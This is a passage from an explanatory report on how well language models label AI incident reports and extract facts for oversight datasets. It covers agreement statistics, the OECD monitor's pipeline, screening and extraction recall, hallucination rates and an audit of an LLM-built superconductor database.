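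Four models scored below chance on the EU level: Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5.2. Their errors weren't strongly skewed towards high or low ratings. Across all the models and prompts, 43% of the wrong ratings were too high and 57% too low.

To fix the problem, the team had Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations and propose five clarifications to the prompt. They tested each clarification separately, then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five kinds of label.

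Opus 4.6 was also the most self-consistent model, at 94% on average, and Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%. Yet Haiku 4.5 was among the best on harm severity, so a more self-consistent model doesn't necessarily agree better with experts.

### Why exact agreement and kappa can diverge

A model can score below chance on ten incidents by making only two mistakes. Suppose reviewers and two models rate the same ten invented incidents for physical harm on the tracker's scale from 1 to 5.

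| Incident | Consensus | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 to 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Model A matches the consensus on eight incidents but is three steps off on two others, for a total squared penalty of 9 + 9 = 18. Model B matches on only six but is just one step off on four others, for a total of 4.

Weighted kappa compares that penalty with the one expected by chance. The chance penalty per incident is the average squared gap across all pairings of a consensus rating with a rating the model gave. It is 1.62 for Model A and 1.78 for Model B, or 16.2 and 17.8 over ten incidents.

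κ for Model A = 1 − 18 / 16.2 = −0.11

κ for Model B = 1 − 4 / 17.8 = 0.78

Model A missed the only serious incident and raised a false alarm about a harmless one. It still reached 80% exact agreement because nearly all the incidents were harmless.

With so few incidents, a single rating can also change kappa a lot. If Model A had rated the tenth incident correctly, its kappa would have risen from −0.11 to 0.62, which is above the pilot's human baseline on either scale. A negative score is therefore weak evidence against any one model in the pilot. Half of the models scored below zero on the same label, which is stronger evidence of a problem with the instructions.

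The reviewers' kappa of 0.31 on harm severity may partly reflect the same effect. Few incidents cause ten kinds of harm, so most of the 100 ratings were probably at the bottom of the scale. A few large disagreements can then lower kappa even if the reviewers usually gave the same number.

### Did Opus 4.6 match the experts?

The team tested the revised prompt on the same ten incidents they had used to write it. Opus 4.6 proposed the clarifications after reading where the models had disagreed with the consensus on those incidents, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The team also tried several prompts and reported the best result, which makes a high score by chance more likely. A model that is right 70% of the time will get at least nine out of ten right about once in seven attempts.

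The human baseline is also easier to beat than it appears, because the team compared the models with the consensus but compared the human reviewers with each other. If two reviewers agree on 70% of labels and the consensus always matches at least one of them, each reviewer agrees with the consensus on 85% of labels on average. A model that agrees with the consensus on 75% of labels would then beat the 70% baseline but do worse than the average reviewer.

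The 85% overstates how well the reviewers did, because they were scored against a consensus they wrote themselves. A fairer test would compare the model with each reviewer's original labels, to see whether it agrees with the reviewers as often as they agree with each other. The pilot already collected the data for this, so the test would take almost no extra work.

The 100 severity ratings consist of ten ratings for each of ten incidents. A rater who misunderstands a report will probably get several of its ratings wrong, so these are not 100 separate tests. The two experts' agreement of 0.31 is also so weak that matching it would not show that a model's severity ratings are any good.

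The initiative acknowledges that the sample is small and treats differences of one or two incidents as noise. It plans a larger study and suggests that having more reviewers per incident would make the consensus more reliable. Because it developed the prompt on the pilot sample, it will also set aside some human-reviewed incidents to check the tracker's performance. It then plans to reclassify the whole database with the new model and prompts, which could itself shift the published trends.

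The results of that study had not appeared by early December 2026. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says on the tracker's page for browsing individual incidents that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two experts agree with each other, and promises an article. That fits the pilot's findings, but users can't tell from the page how few incidents the pilot covered.

### Larger and fairer tests

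The most encouraging result for these categories comes from a study outside the project, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026). The study used Claude Opus 5.5 to sort 9,001 incidents into the same 24 subdomains, to find out whether companies had warned investors about each type of risk before it caused harm. The model had to support every label with a quotation and an explanation. On 100 incidents, the kappa between its labels and a human coder's was 0.92.

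The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 also coded a fixed 10% of the incidents. Over three runs, its kappa with Opus 5.5 was 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk, but only 0.66 to 0.84 on which organisation had deployed the system. A regulator may care more about the deployer label, since it determines who is held responsible for the harm.

This test covered ten times as many incidents as the MIT pilot and used newer models. The agreement score of 0.92 combines several kinds of label, so agreement on subdomains alone could be higher or lower. Only one person coded the incidents, so the test did not measure how well two people would have agreed. The two models came from the same company, so they may make the same mistakes.

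Confusing two subdomains in the same domain would make little difference to the study's conclusion. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to company filings from before and after the event, and in 50% of these the company hadn't disclosed that type of risk either before or after. When they used the seven broad domains instead of the 24 subdomains, the share was still 42%, so such mistakes can't explain most of the gap in disclosure.

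*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test with a fairer comparison, treating the model as one more rater alongside three or four people. Claude 3.5 Haiku, already an old model by then, judged whether incidents fitted two questions, one about injury or damage involving self-driving vehicles and the other about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

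| Question | Judgement | Model with people (kappa) | People with each other (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | Right subject | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| | Right harmful event | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| | Both | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Chatbots and self-harm | Right subject | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| | Right harmful event | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| | Both | 0.81 | 0.68 |

On the combined judgement, the model agreed with people better than people agreed with each other. But it was far behind on recognising the harmful event in vehicle cases, a weakness the combined score hides. Mengesha and colleagues call the test a sanity check because they compared so few pairs of raters and ran the model only once. They suspect the model's answers had leaked to one person, whose labels on the chatbot question matched the model's perfectly.

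*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) reached a similar result when it sorted organisations' responses to incidents. It measured agreement partly with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two raters share by the number that either used. The model scored 0.76 and 0.81 with the two annotators, who scored 0.66 with each other. One would expect this if the model's labels contained less random error than either person's, though the model could also share their biases.

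Despite the overall score, agreement was very weak in some categories. For "Conflict of Interest Protections", kappa was only 0.17 between the annotators and 0.21 between the model and one of them. When both people and models struggle with a category, it is probably poorly defined, and a better model won't help much.

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models vote on how to classify 6,639 incidents, most of them about security, and treated a unanimous vote as a sign of confidence. Its measurements were weaker for the 342 incidents written like news stories, on topics such as discrimination and deepfakes, than for the security incidents. Oversight databases consist largely of such stories, so models that classify technical security reports accurately may be less accurate on them.

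### Earlier studies

Older tests were mostly small, and their results varied. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people tagged five security incidents and agreed with one another at an average Jaccard index of 0.71. ChatGPT's agreement with them was about 0.55, and the study recommended using language models only to support human annotation.

In *Advancing AI Incidents Classification*, Chen, Do and colleagues (2025) asked two experts to score classifications out of ten without knowing whether GPT-4 or a person had made them. GPT-4's classifications averaged 7.73 and people's averaged 7.17, though GPT-4's scores varied more. The averages came from 11 incidents for GPT-4 and 9 for people, so one group may have had easier cases.

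The experts criticised the human work for typing errors, wrong places and inconsistent labels for harm. GPT-4 was marked wrong for putting Stanford University in Stanford rather than Palo Alto, but the reference answer was arguably the mistake, since the university's postal address is in Stanford.

A larger early test, *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), used GPT-4 Turbo to identify what organisations had done to repair the harm in 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection. On 200 incidents labelled by people, the model was 87% accurate on the type of action and 79% accurate on who was responsible for it. If most types of action are rare, the model could score high accuracy while missing many of them.

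### The OECD's automated monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly high-income countries, lets models decide which events enter its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor as well as how to label them. By early December 2026, the monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, compared with 1,600 incidents in the MIT tracker. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet done so.

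The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor uses language models to classify news events. Event Registry, a commercial service, collects more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events each day concern AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reads a summary of each and discards those that seem unrelated to harm. The larger GPT-4o then classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.

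The same two models also classify the individual articles, and the most common label replaces the event's first one. If two of the three articles about an "incident" describe only a hazard, the event is relabelled as a hazard. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, uses three articles from different, highly ranked news outlets to write the summary and fill in fields such as the type of harm, its severity and who was affected. Finally, it compares the event with the ten most similar entries and decides whether any belong together.

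The OECD reports no accuracy figure for this process, which it introduced in November 2024. It says that about ten of the 1,000 daily events become entries, but on the same page it also gives an average of 30 a day. If only ten of the 1,000 events belonged in the database, and the models accepted all ten plus 1% of the others, about half of the new entries would be wrong.

The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a test of the method used before November 2024. RoBERTa, a smaller language model, identified sentences about AI incidents with 89% precision and 90% recall. But the test contained 245 sentences about incidents and only 94 others. The figures imply that the model wrongly accepted about 27 of those 94, or 29%. The testers had chosen difficult negatives, so this rate would be lower on ordinary news, but precision is unlikely to reach 89% when only about 1% of events qualify.

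A related model then classified the harm. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 76% for severity, 67% for the groups harmed and 57% for the type of harm. These results show that a system can be good at spotting incidents and much worse at labelling them, though they don't show how accurate the newer models are.

Counting entries can also exaggerate a rise in incidents, even if every entry has the correct label. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm and found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, nearly a tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

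The OECD's four-day window for collecting articles probably causes some of the duplicates. Lawsuits and follow-up stories often appear months later, and the OECD says such articles are likely to enter the monitor as separate events.

Other projects try to remove these entries before classifying the rest. Allmendinger and colleagues first checked whether an AI system had contributed to actual harm in each OECD record, then merged duplicates across three databases. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that accepts an article as an incident report only if it identifies an actor, an AI system, a type of incident and a time or place. The pipeline sets commentary aside, and a separate model estimates whether two reports describe the same event.

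### Errors that come from the news

A classifier can also label a report correctly when the report is misleading. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) gives the example of an Amazon recruiting tool that ranked women lower. Some articles blamed sexist training data, while others wrongly described the algorithm as better than human judgement. A model's answer about the cause would depend on which articles it read, and the OECD's process uses only three for this step.

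Agreement tests can't detect errors that come from the incident reports if the model and the reviewers read the same ones. In the MIT pilot, the reviewers had to ignore anything they already knew about an incident. This sensibly isolated the model's classification errors, but even a perfect kappa would mean only that the labels fitted the reports.

Sometimes the reports don't contain the necessary fact. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings, 865 had no usable date for when the harm began. For those, they used the date under which the database listed the incident, and they checked that their results held with either kind of date.

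The categories can also be too broad. Ledford found 600 US incidents that the OECD's monitor had marked as affecting "workers", but the label covers both people whose jobs AI changes and the engineers who build AI. A model could apply the label perfectly and still give a labour regulator a list that mixes two very different problems.

These difficulties remain when people edit the databases. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) warns that the people who submit and review incidents bring their own biases and interpret harms differently, and it recommends regular audits of the databases. An audit of existing records would still miss harms that nobody recorded.

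According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident reaches a database only if someone notices the harm, recognises AI's role, keeps a record and reports it, and the database then picks up the report and accepts it. A shocking chatbot response in the United States can get through these steps quickly, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may run for years and be replaced without any journalist writing about it. Companies' own disclosures add few of the missing incidents, since Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies involved reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents.

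## How much do models miss?

Models cannot label incidents that nobody reported, and they also miss some of the documents and facts that are available to them. Researchers who automate systematic reviews have measured the rate of such misses in two tasks, screening and extraction. In screening, a model decides whether a document is relevant, usually from its title and abstract, and a miss is a relevant document that it rejects. In extraction, the model already has the right document, and a miss is a fact that the reviewers wanted but the model left out.

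Models miss less when screening documents than when extracting facts from them. In the larger screening tests from 2025 and 2026, they usually kept more than 80% of the relevant documents, about as many as people did or more. Recall in extraction ranged from about 20% to 85%, depending mostly on the kind of fact and how precisely the prompt described it.

### Screening: is this document relevant?

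The strongest result comes from otto-SR, a workflow that *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) tested on 32,357 records from five published reviews. It found 96.7% of the relevant records and correctly excluded 97.9% of the irrelevant ones. Graduate-level researchers correctly excluded almost the same share of irrelevant records (98.1%) but found only 81.7% of the relevant ones. Christian Cao, who presented the work at a conference in May 2026, called this "superhuman performance".

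However, otto-SR was scored against the original reviews' final decisions, so it lost marks for finding studies that the original reviewers had overlooked. Such oversights may be common. When the team repeated and updated 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for strict methods, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors had found 64. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews.

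Human screeners performed at a similar level in another study, *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*. The best person caught 77.5% of the relevant records in an 800-record test. The best of six older models caught all of them, although the testers used the same records to choose the prompts.

Models may lose this lead when relevance is hard to define. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared how humans and models screened 1,131 records for a review of what people's gaze means to others. A study could track eye movements and still be irrelevant, or be relevant without using the review's terms. In its two main runs, GPT-5.4 found 82% to 83% of the 316 studies known to be eligible, about the same as the human screeners. GPT-5.4 and the humans each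 kept between 42% and 45% of all records for a full reading. Gemini 3.1 found 84% of the eligible studies but kept 57% of all records.

The true sensitivities may be lower, because nobody read 272 of the records in full and some of those may have been eligible. For the same reason, the study can't give a specificity for the whole set. Deciding whether a news story describes an AI incident is probably more like this task than like recognising a drug trial.

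Some published scores hide the number of misses. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewPilot*, tested recent models on 5,614 records about four infectious diseases, of which 854 (15.2%) were relevant. They report "macro recall", which is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and the share of records that each system kept. Those two numbers are enough to work out the sensitivity. For ReviewPilot with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna:

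(sensitivity + specificity) / 2 = 0.861

0.152 × sensitivity + 0.848 × (1 − specificity) = 0.274

The solution is a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 84%. The same calculation works for the two comparison systems, an earlier tool called AgentSLR and a single plain prompt. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity.

| System | gpt-6-luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
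| ReviewPilot | 89%, 84% | 87%, 85% | 91%, 82% |
| AgentSLR | 90%, 77% | 91%, 77% | 96%, 67% |
| Single prompt | 91%, 75% | 95%, 64% | 97%, 54% |

With every model, ReviewPilot had the best macro recall because it discarded more of the irrelevant studies, but it also missed more relevant studies than any other method. A team that wants to save reading time might prefer ReviewPilot, but one that must not miss a disclosure might do better with the plain prompt, which leaves more studies to read.

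Models that find every relevant record in a test can still miss some in use. Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, combined the votes of several open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and chose a combination that missed no relevant records in their test set. They then ran it on another 40,981 records. It discarded 36,816 and kept 4,165, of which 1,767 were relevant. They checked a random 500 of the discarded records by hand and found that 2 were relevant.

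Even an error rate of 0.4%, applied to all the discarded records, implies about 147 missed papers and a sensitivity of about 92%. This estimate is based on only two misses, so the true number of missed papers could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 530, which puts sensitivity between 77% and 99%. The test set was too small to show this because it came from a sample with only 52 relevant records.

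Sensitivity scores also leave out documents that the system could not open. ReviewPilot failed to download 153 of the 980 reports it had selected in one trial review and 336 of 1,705 in another. Oversight projects face the same problem with dead links and paywalled news.

### Extraction: does the model take out every fact?

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, gave GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 the full text of 58 randomised trials on hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. The trials came from six published meta-analyses, which pool the numbers from many studies. The tests took place in April 2025. The team extracted the reference answers by hand. Gemini marked the models' answers, and its marks matched those of human reviewers on 96% of a blind sample of 900.

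The ranges in the table run from the worst of the three models to the best.

| Type of data | Precision, customised prompt | Recall, general prompt | Recall, customised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical results | 81–95% | 21–45% | 38–76% |
| Quality assessment (such as randomisation and blinding) | 86–95% | 70–76% | 73–78% |
| Study information (such as authors and patients) | 75–89% | 52–75% | 76–84% |

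Most of what the models wrote down was right. Missing fields made up 88% of all errors, and wrong values made up 10%.

The general prompt asked for a trial's characteristics and outcomes. The customised prompts named the outcomes to look for, such as bone density at the hip and spine. They hardly changed precision but raised recall by an average of 14.8 percentage points, which the paper's abstract describes as "up to 15%". For Gemini on statistical results, recall rose by 31 points.

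Part of the low recall with the general prompt probably comes from how the test was set up. The reference answers contained only the outcomes that the meta-analyses used, and the general prompt didn't tell the models which those were. A transparency index already has a definition for each indicator, so the results with customised prompts are the fairer guide. Even with those prompts, the best model missed 24% of the statistical results.

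Two other remedies helped less. Asking a model to review its own answers raised recall by 1.8 points on average, and merging the three models' answers raised it by 5.9. For statistical results, the merged answers had slightly lower recall (43%) than Gemini alone (45%). The merging rule favoured values on which two models agreed, so it may have discarded facts that only one model had found. To reduce omissions, a project should keep whatever any model finds and have a person check it.

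Newer systems do better on well-defined facts. Otto-SR was right on 93.1% of 4,495 data points, compared with 79.7% for people. ReviewPilot, using gpt-6-luna, had 84% recall and 74% precision on five fields from 178 epidemiology papers. Its scoring counted some correctly empty fields as successes, which raises both figures.

Models miss much more when a field is open-ended. Zabaleta and Lin had 22 open-weight models extract six fields from 888 papers. Accuracy reached 97% for the year of publication, but even the strongest models recovered only 30% of the evaluation results and 25% of the limitations that researchers had noted.

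Some of those omissions may be differences of opinion about what was worth noting. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared 75 long answers and found 67 omissions by GPT-5 of information that experts had included, along with 62 additions that the papers supported but the experts had left out. A person who fills in an open-ended field alone probably misses a lot too.

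Li and colleagues turn their results into three levels of automation:

- Study information is ready for automation now, and people need only glance at the items that the system flags.
- For quality assessment, a model can fill in a draft and point to the evidence, but a person has to review it.
- Statistical results require a person to confirm every main figure against the source, because a small error can change a meta-analysis's conclusion.

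These levels depend on both how often models make an error and how much damage it does, so an oversight project would need to sort its own fields into them. A missing detail about a trial's location rarely matters in a meta-analysis, but in an AI index, a simple yes-or-no field on outside safety testing may be the one that regulators and journalists quote.

### How much weight can these figures bear?

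Researchers often test systems they built themselves, and they can easily make a system look better than it is by adjusting the prompt until it scores well on the test records. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, checked for protection against this in 440 tests from 229 studies. In all but one of the tests (99.8%), the researchers didn't report fixing the test set before they tuned their prompts.

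The studies averaged 0.52 out of 1 for how completely they reported their methods, but only 0.30 for model details and 0.12 for the study protocol. A study may have used a safeguard without reporting it, and Lai and colleagues rated 61% of their assessments as having a low risk of bias. The problem has continued since their search ended in December 2025. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that they refined ReviewPilot's screening using scores from the same records on which they report its results.

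The sensitivities are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for a project with new documents. Comparisons within a study are more reliable, so models are probably worse at listing a paper's limitations than at identifying its year, even if the exact percentages are wrong.

### Why an empty field needs more evidence

An index that misses a disclosure contains a false statement about a company, whereas a systematic review that misses one trial out of 40 may still report almost the same average. Some of the most important findings in oversight data also come from empty fields. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the AI Agent Index's 1,350 fields, including most of the safety fields (135 of 240).

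The index uses "None found" when a search turns up nothing, "None" when an absence is confirmed, and "Not applicable" when the question doesn't fit, as with the parent company of an independent developer. While they worked, annotators could also write "UNSURE" if the information might exist somewhere. GPT-5.2's instructions for checking the entries included all of these labels except "None", so the model had no label to distinguish a confirmed absence from a failed search.

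A quotation with a link can prove that a company disclosed something, and anyone can check it in a minute. A quotation can also support "None" if the company states that its product lacks a feature. But the only evidence for "None found" is the quality of the search, including the sites it covered, the terms and languages it used, and its date. Staufer and colleagues searched in English and Mandarin, and warn that they may understate what companies publish in other languages. They also asked the companies for corrections, but only 4 of 30 sent substantive comments.

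Cruz (2026), in *PARIS*, describes an AI system that reviewed the research on automating systematic reviews and found no papers about removing duplicate records, although tools for this exist. Cruz blamed the search queries. Someone who didn't already know about those tools could easily have concluded that there was a gap in the research.

How much an empty field proves depends on the search's sensitivity (s) and on the share of fields for which the company did publish something (d):

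Share of empty fields that are truly empty = (1 − d) / (1 − d + d × (1 − s))

Suppose a search finds 90% of what a company discloses. If the company discloses 20% of the items, 98% of the empty fields are correct. If it discloses 90%, only 53% are correct, and the rest are items the search missed. An empty field is therefore much weaker evidence of non-disclosure when a company publishes a lot, and a project with little time should recheck such companies' empty fields first.

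Findings can also depend on sensitivity. Staufer and colleagues found information for 105 of the 240 safety fields. If information existed for 120 or more, the conclusion that most fields have none would be false. The conclusion therefore holds only if the search found more than 87.5% of what was available (105 / 120). Seven experts and a second round of checks may well have found that much, but many of the systems in this section would not have.

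### Estimating what nobody found

A project can compare the problems a person and a model each found to estimate how many both missed. Ecologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose a person finds 40 facts about a company and a model, searching separately, finds 45. They have 36 in common. The model found 36 of the person's 40 facts, or 90%. If it also found 90% of all the facts that exist, its 45 facts imply a total of 50:

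Estimated total = 40 × 45 / 36 = 50

Together they found 40 + 45 − 36 = 49 different facts, so about one is still missing.

This works only if finding a fact in one search doesn't change its chance of turning up in the other. But some facts are harder for everyone to find. If the company had also published ten facts in a scanned annex that neither searcher could read, all three counts and the estimate of 50 would stay the same, but the true total would be 60, and 11 facts would be missing instead of one.

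The estimate is also too low if both searchers find a few of the hard facts, for example if each finds 90% of the easy facts and 20% of the hard ones.

| Facts | True total | Person | Model | Both | Found by either | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 | 99 | 100 |
| Hard | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 18 | 50 |
| All together | 150 | 100 | 100 | 83 | 117 | 120 |

Treating all the facts as one group gives an estimate of about 3 missing, when the real number is 33. Estimating easy and hard facts separately gives the right answer, so it helps to split the data by language or type of document. But the estimate of 50 hard facts depends on just two that the searchers had in common. If they had shared only one, the estimate would have been 100.

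Figalová and colleagues' study shows how large this error can be in practice. They ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions. Each run found about 261 of the 316 eligible studies, and 29 studies turned up in only one of the two runs. The formula gives an estimated total of about 276 from these counts, almost exactly the number the two runs found between them. By that estimate the runs missed almost nothing, but they actually missed at least 40 eligible studies.

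Two runs of the same model are an extreme case, and a person and a model probably share fewer blind spots, but a project should still usually treat the estimate as a minimum. The two searches also have to be separate. GPT-5.2 saw the experts' entries when it checked the AI Agent Index, so comparing its findings with theirs wouldn't give a valid estimate. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a better candidate, because its agent and its human team both searched for information on the same six companies. Each missed material that the other found, and counting the individual facts could give a rough idea of how many both missed.

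## How often do models record something the source does not say?

Models given the source document rarely make values up. In most tests, they made up fewer than 2% of values. More often, they copy a real value but attach it to the wrong thing. Some studies count that as a hallucination and others don't, which can change the reported hallucination rate severalfold.

### Four kinds of unsupported value

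The table shows four mistakes that a model could make with documents from Northlake, the invented company.

| Problem | What the source says | What the model records |
|---|---|---|
| The value appears nowhere | The technical report covers energy but never mentions water | "Water used in training: 3 million litres" |
| A real value has the wrong subject | The final run used 4.1 GWh for the large model and 0.6 GWh for the small one | "Large model: 0.6 GWh" |
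| The status is wrong | "We plan to commission an outside safety test next spring" | "Outside safety test: yes" |
| The version is out of date | The March policy promised incident reports within 72 hours, but the September policy replaced that with 15 days | "Reports incidents within 72 hours" |

Searching the documents for each recorded value would catch only the water figure, because the other three entries are based on text that exists. The reporting deadline is a borderline case. If the field cites the September policy, the source doesn't support the value. If it cites the March policy, the value matches its source, but an old promise is recorded as a current one.

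The models in these examples had something to read. Models that answer from memory invent far more. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, published in March 2026, had ten models write academic references and classed between 11.4% (GPT-5 mini) and 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of each model's references as fabricated. A model could also fill in dataset fields about a famous AI company from memory, so a project should require a source for every value.

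### The rate depends on what counts

Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, separated invented values from misplaced ones. In 2024, they had three models extract 712 values from 36 medical studies, most of them about treating sepsis and shock. They called a value "fabricated" if they judged it a hallucination. They called it "incorrect" if the model had extracted it wrongly, for example from the wrong patient group or the wrong point in time. These are the counts from the first of three rounds, with the percentages worked out from all 712 values:

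| Model | Fabricated | Incorrect | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 (0.6%) | 32 (4.5%) | 36 (5.1%) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3 (0.4%) | 18 (2.5%) | 21 (2.9%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12 (1.7%) | 31 (4.4%) | 43 (6.0%) |

Counting both kinds makes the rate roughly four to nine times as high. All three models are more than two years old, so the gap between the columns is more useful than the individual rates.

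Other studies report rates in the same range. *Hallucination vs interpretation* (Long, Boscardin and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as inaccurate data with no grounding in the source, and reports an inaccuracy rate of 1.51%. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (2026) describes an older test in which about 2.5% of single models' answers were hallucinations, compared with 0.25% of the answers on which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed.

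Elicit, a company that sells an AI tool for systematic reviews, reports a hallucination rate of 1.0% for its tool. It says this matched experienced human reviewers in a randomised noninferiority trial with 5,100 data points. Such a trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. Elicit's announcement refers to a preprint, but gives neither the margin nor a definition of hallucination. At rates this low, a tool could hallucinate twice as often as people and still pass if the margin were two percentage points.

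Independent tests of Elicit's tool used earlier versions and different measures. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (2025) compared seven items from each of 20 trials. It found that 4.3% of the tool's answers, about six, deviated from the human reviewer's, and that almost half were only "partially equal". *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues) tested Elicit and ChatGPT and found seven confabulations, 4% of the extracted data. *Evaluating the AI Tool “Elicit” as a Semi-Automated Second Reviewer* (Hilkenmeier, Pelzer and colleagues, 2025) found that Elicit was 81.4% accurate on 602 data points, compared with 86.7% for people.

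These results don't refute the 1.0%, because a tool can get nearly a fifth of its answers wrong while inventing very few of them. A high accuracy score doesn't confirm it either. In November 2026, *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues from Pfizer and Elicit, reported 95.6% accuracy on 319 extraction tasks, but not how many of the remaining answers were invented.

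A more mechanical test is to search the document for the quotation a model gives as evidence. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, scoring the similarity between each quotation and the PDF's text from 0 to 100. It found no match for 7.7% of quotations when a match required a score of 80, and for 6.1% when it required 70. Excluding evidence from tables and figures lowered these rates to 1.4% and 0.6%.

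Some of those failures may be false alarms, because software that converts a PDF to text can scramble a table that the model read correctly. But models also make real mistakes with tables. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a model that extracted 12 rows of results from a cancer trial in a single pass. Eight rows had at least one error and two were missing. This example is meant to illustrate why one pass isn't enough, so it is weak evidence of the average error rate.

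The choice of fields matters as much as the definition. One trial of a tool built on OpenAI's o3 reported 100% accuracy. *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"* (Challener and O'Horo, 2026) objected that the tool read only the first 10,000 characters of each paper. It filled in seven fields, such as time, place and theme, that a reader could easily get from the abstract. In the tests that *EviStreams* (2026) reports, how reviewers specified a field mattered far more than which model they used.

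### Five checks on a database of superconductors

*Auditing a superconducting database built by a large language model* (Lu, November 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of what automatic checks can catch. It describes how MiniMax-M3.1-Flash read about 26,000 papers on superconductors, which are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. The database's main field is that temperature, given in kelvin (K).

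The model proposed 19,576 records, and 8,076 of them (41%) named a material that isn't a superconductor. Lu considers this the typical hallucination of a model reading a reference list. A filter removed those records, and the pipeline also applied five checks:

1. Verbatim evidence: the model has to supply a quotation, and a program looks for it in the paper. The program ignores differences in typefaces, dashes and line breaks, but 39 K doesn't match 39.5 K. It doesn't accept a very short quotation on a simple text match, since "Tc 200 K" could turn up in many papers.
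2. Binding to the material: the sentence with the value, or the text around it, has to name the material. Papers often discuss several compounds in one paragraph, and the pipeline had once given magnesium diboride's 39 K to another superconductor.
3. Plausibility: the program rejects temperatures outside the known range for each family of materials. The limit is 200 K for everything except hydrides, which are compounds of hydrogen. Lu would rather lose a real measurement than let in a false one that nobody notices.
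4. How the value was obtained: the program reads the wording around the number and rejects values that the paper predicted rather than measured. If the wording doesn't settle it, the record keeps the value and the extraction model's own opinion of which it is.
5. Agreement across papers: if several papers cover the same compound, the pipeline groups values within 1 K of one another. If no group dominates, it keeps the record with the best documentation.

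After these checks and the merging of duplicates, 3,137 records remained, each with the sentence its value came from.

The checks rejected 659,252 individual values, 98% of them for lack of verbatim evidence. Lu explains that the evidence check fails so often because most papers don't report most properties, so the count isn't a hallucination rate. Lu also doesn't give the total number of values checked, which must be larger than the 195,760 that 19,576 records with up to ten properties each could hold.

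The audit of the remaining records is the better measure. Lu gave 500 of them to another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, along with the full text of each source paper. In 467 cases (93.4%, 95% confidence interval 90.9% to 95.3%), the model found the value in the text and judged the text to be about the right material. A larger DeepSeek model accepted 91.8% and gave the same verdict as the first on most individual records.

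If the 93.4% pass rate holds for the whole database, about 200 of its records would fail the audit. Some of those may be correct, because in 7 of the 33 rejected cases the auditing model could not determine whether the sentence named the material. The audit may also have missed other errors, since the auditing models used the same converted text as the extraction model and could not detect, for example, a decimal point dropped in the conversion.

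### The errors that survived

Lu went through the rejected records by hand. Most of the mistakes have obvious counterparts in data about AI companies and incidents, and the last column gives invented examples.

| Mistake | In the superconductor database | In an oversight dataset |
|---|---|---|
| A group's value goes to one member | 29 K for one iron compound, when the paper gave it for the whole family | A developer's average test score, recorded for one of its models |
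| A limit becomes a value | 40 K, when the paper said "above 40 K" | "At least 200 people affected" becomes 200 |
| A change becomes a level | 0.8 K, which was an increase | "Complaints rose by 30" becomes 30 complaints |
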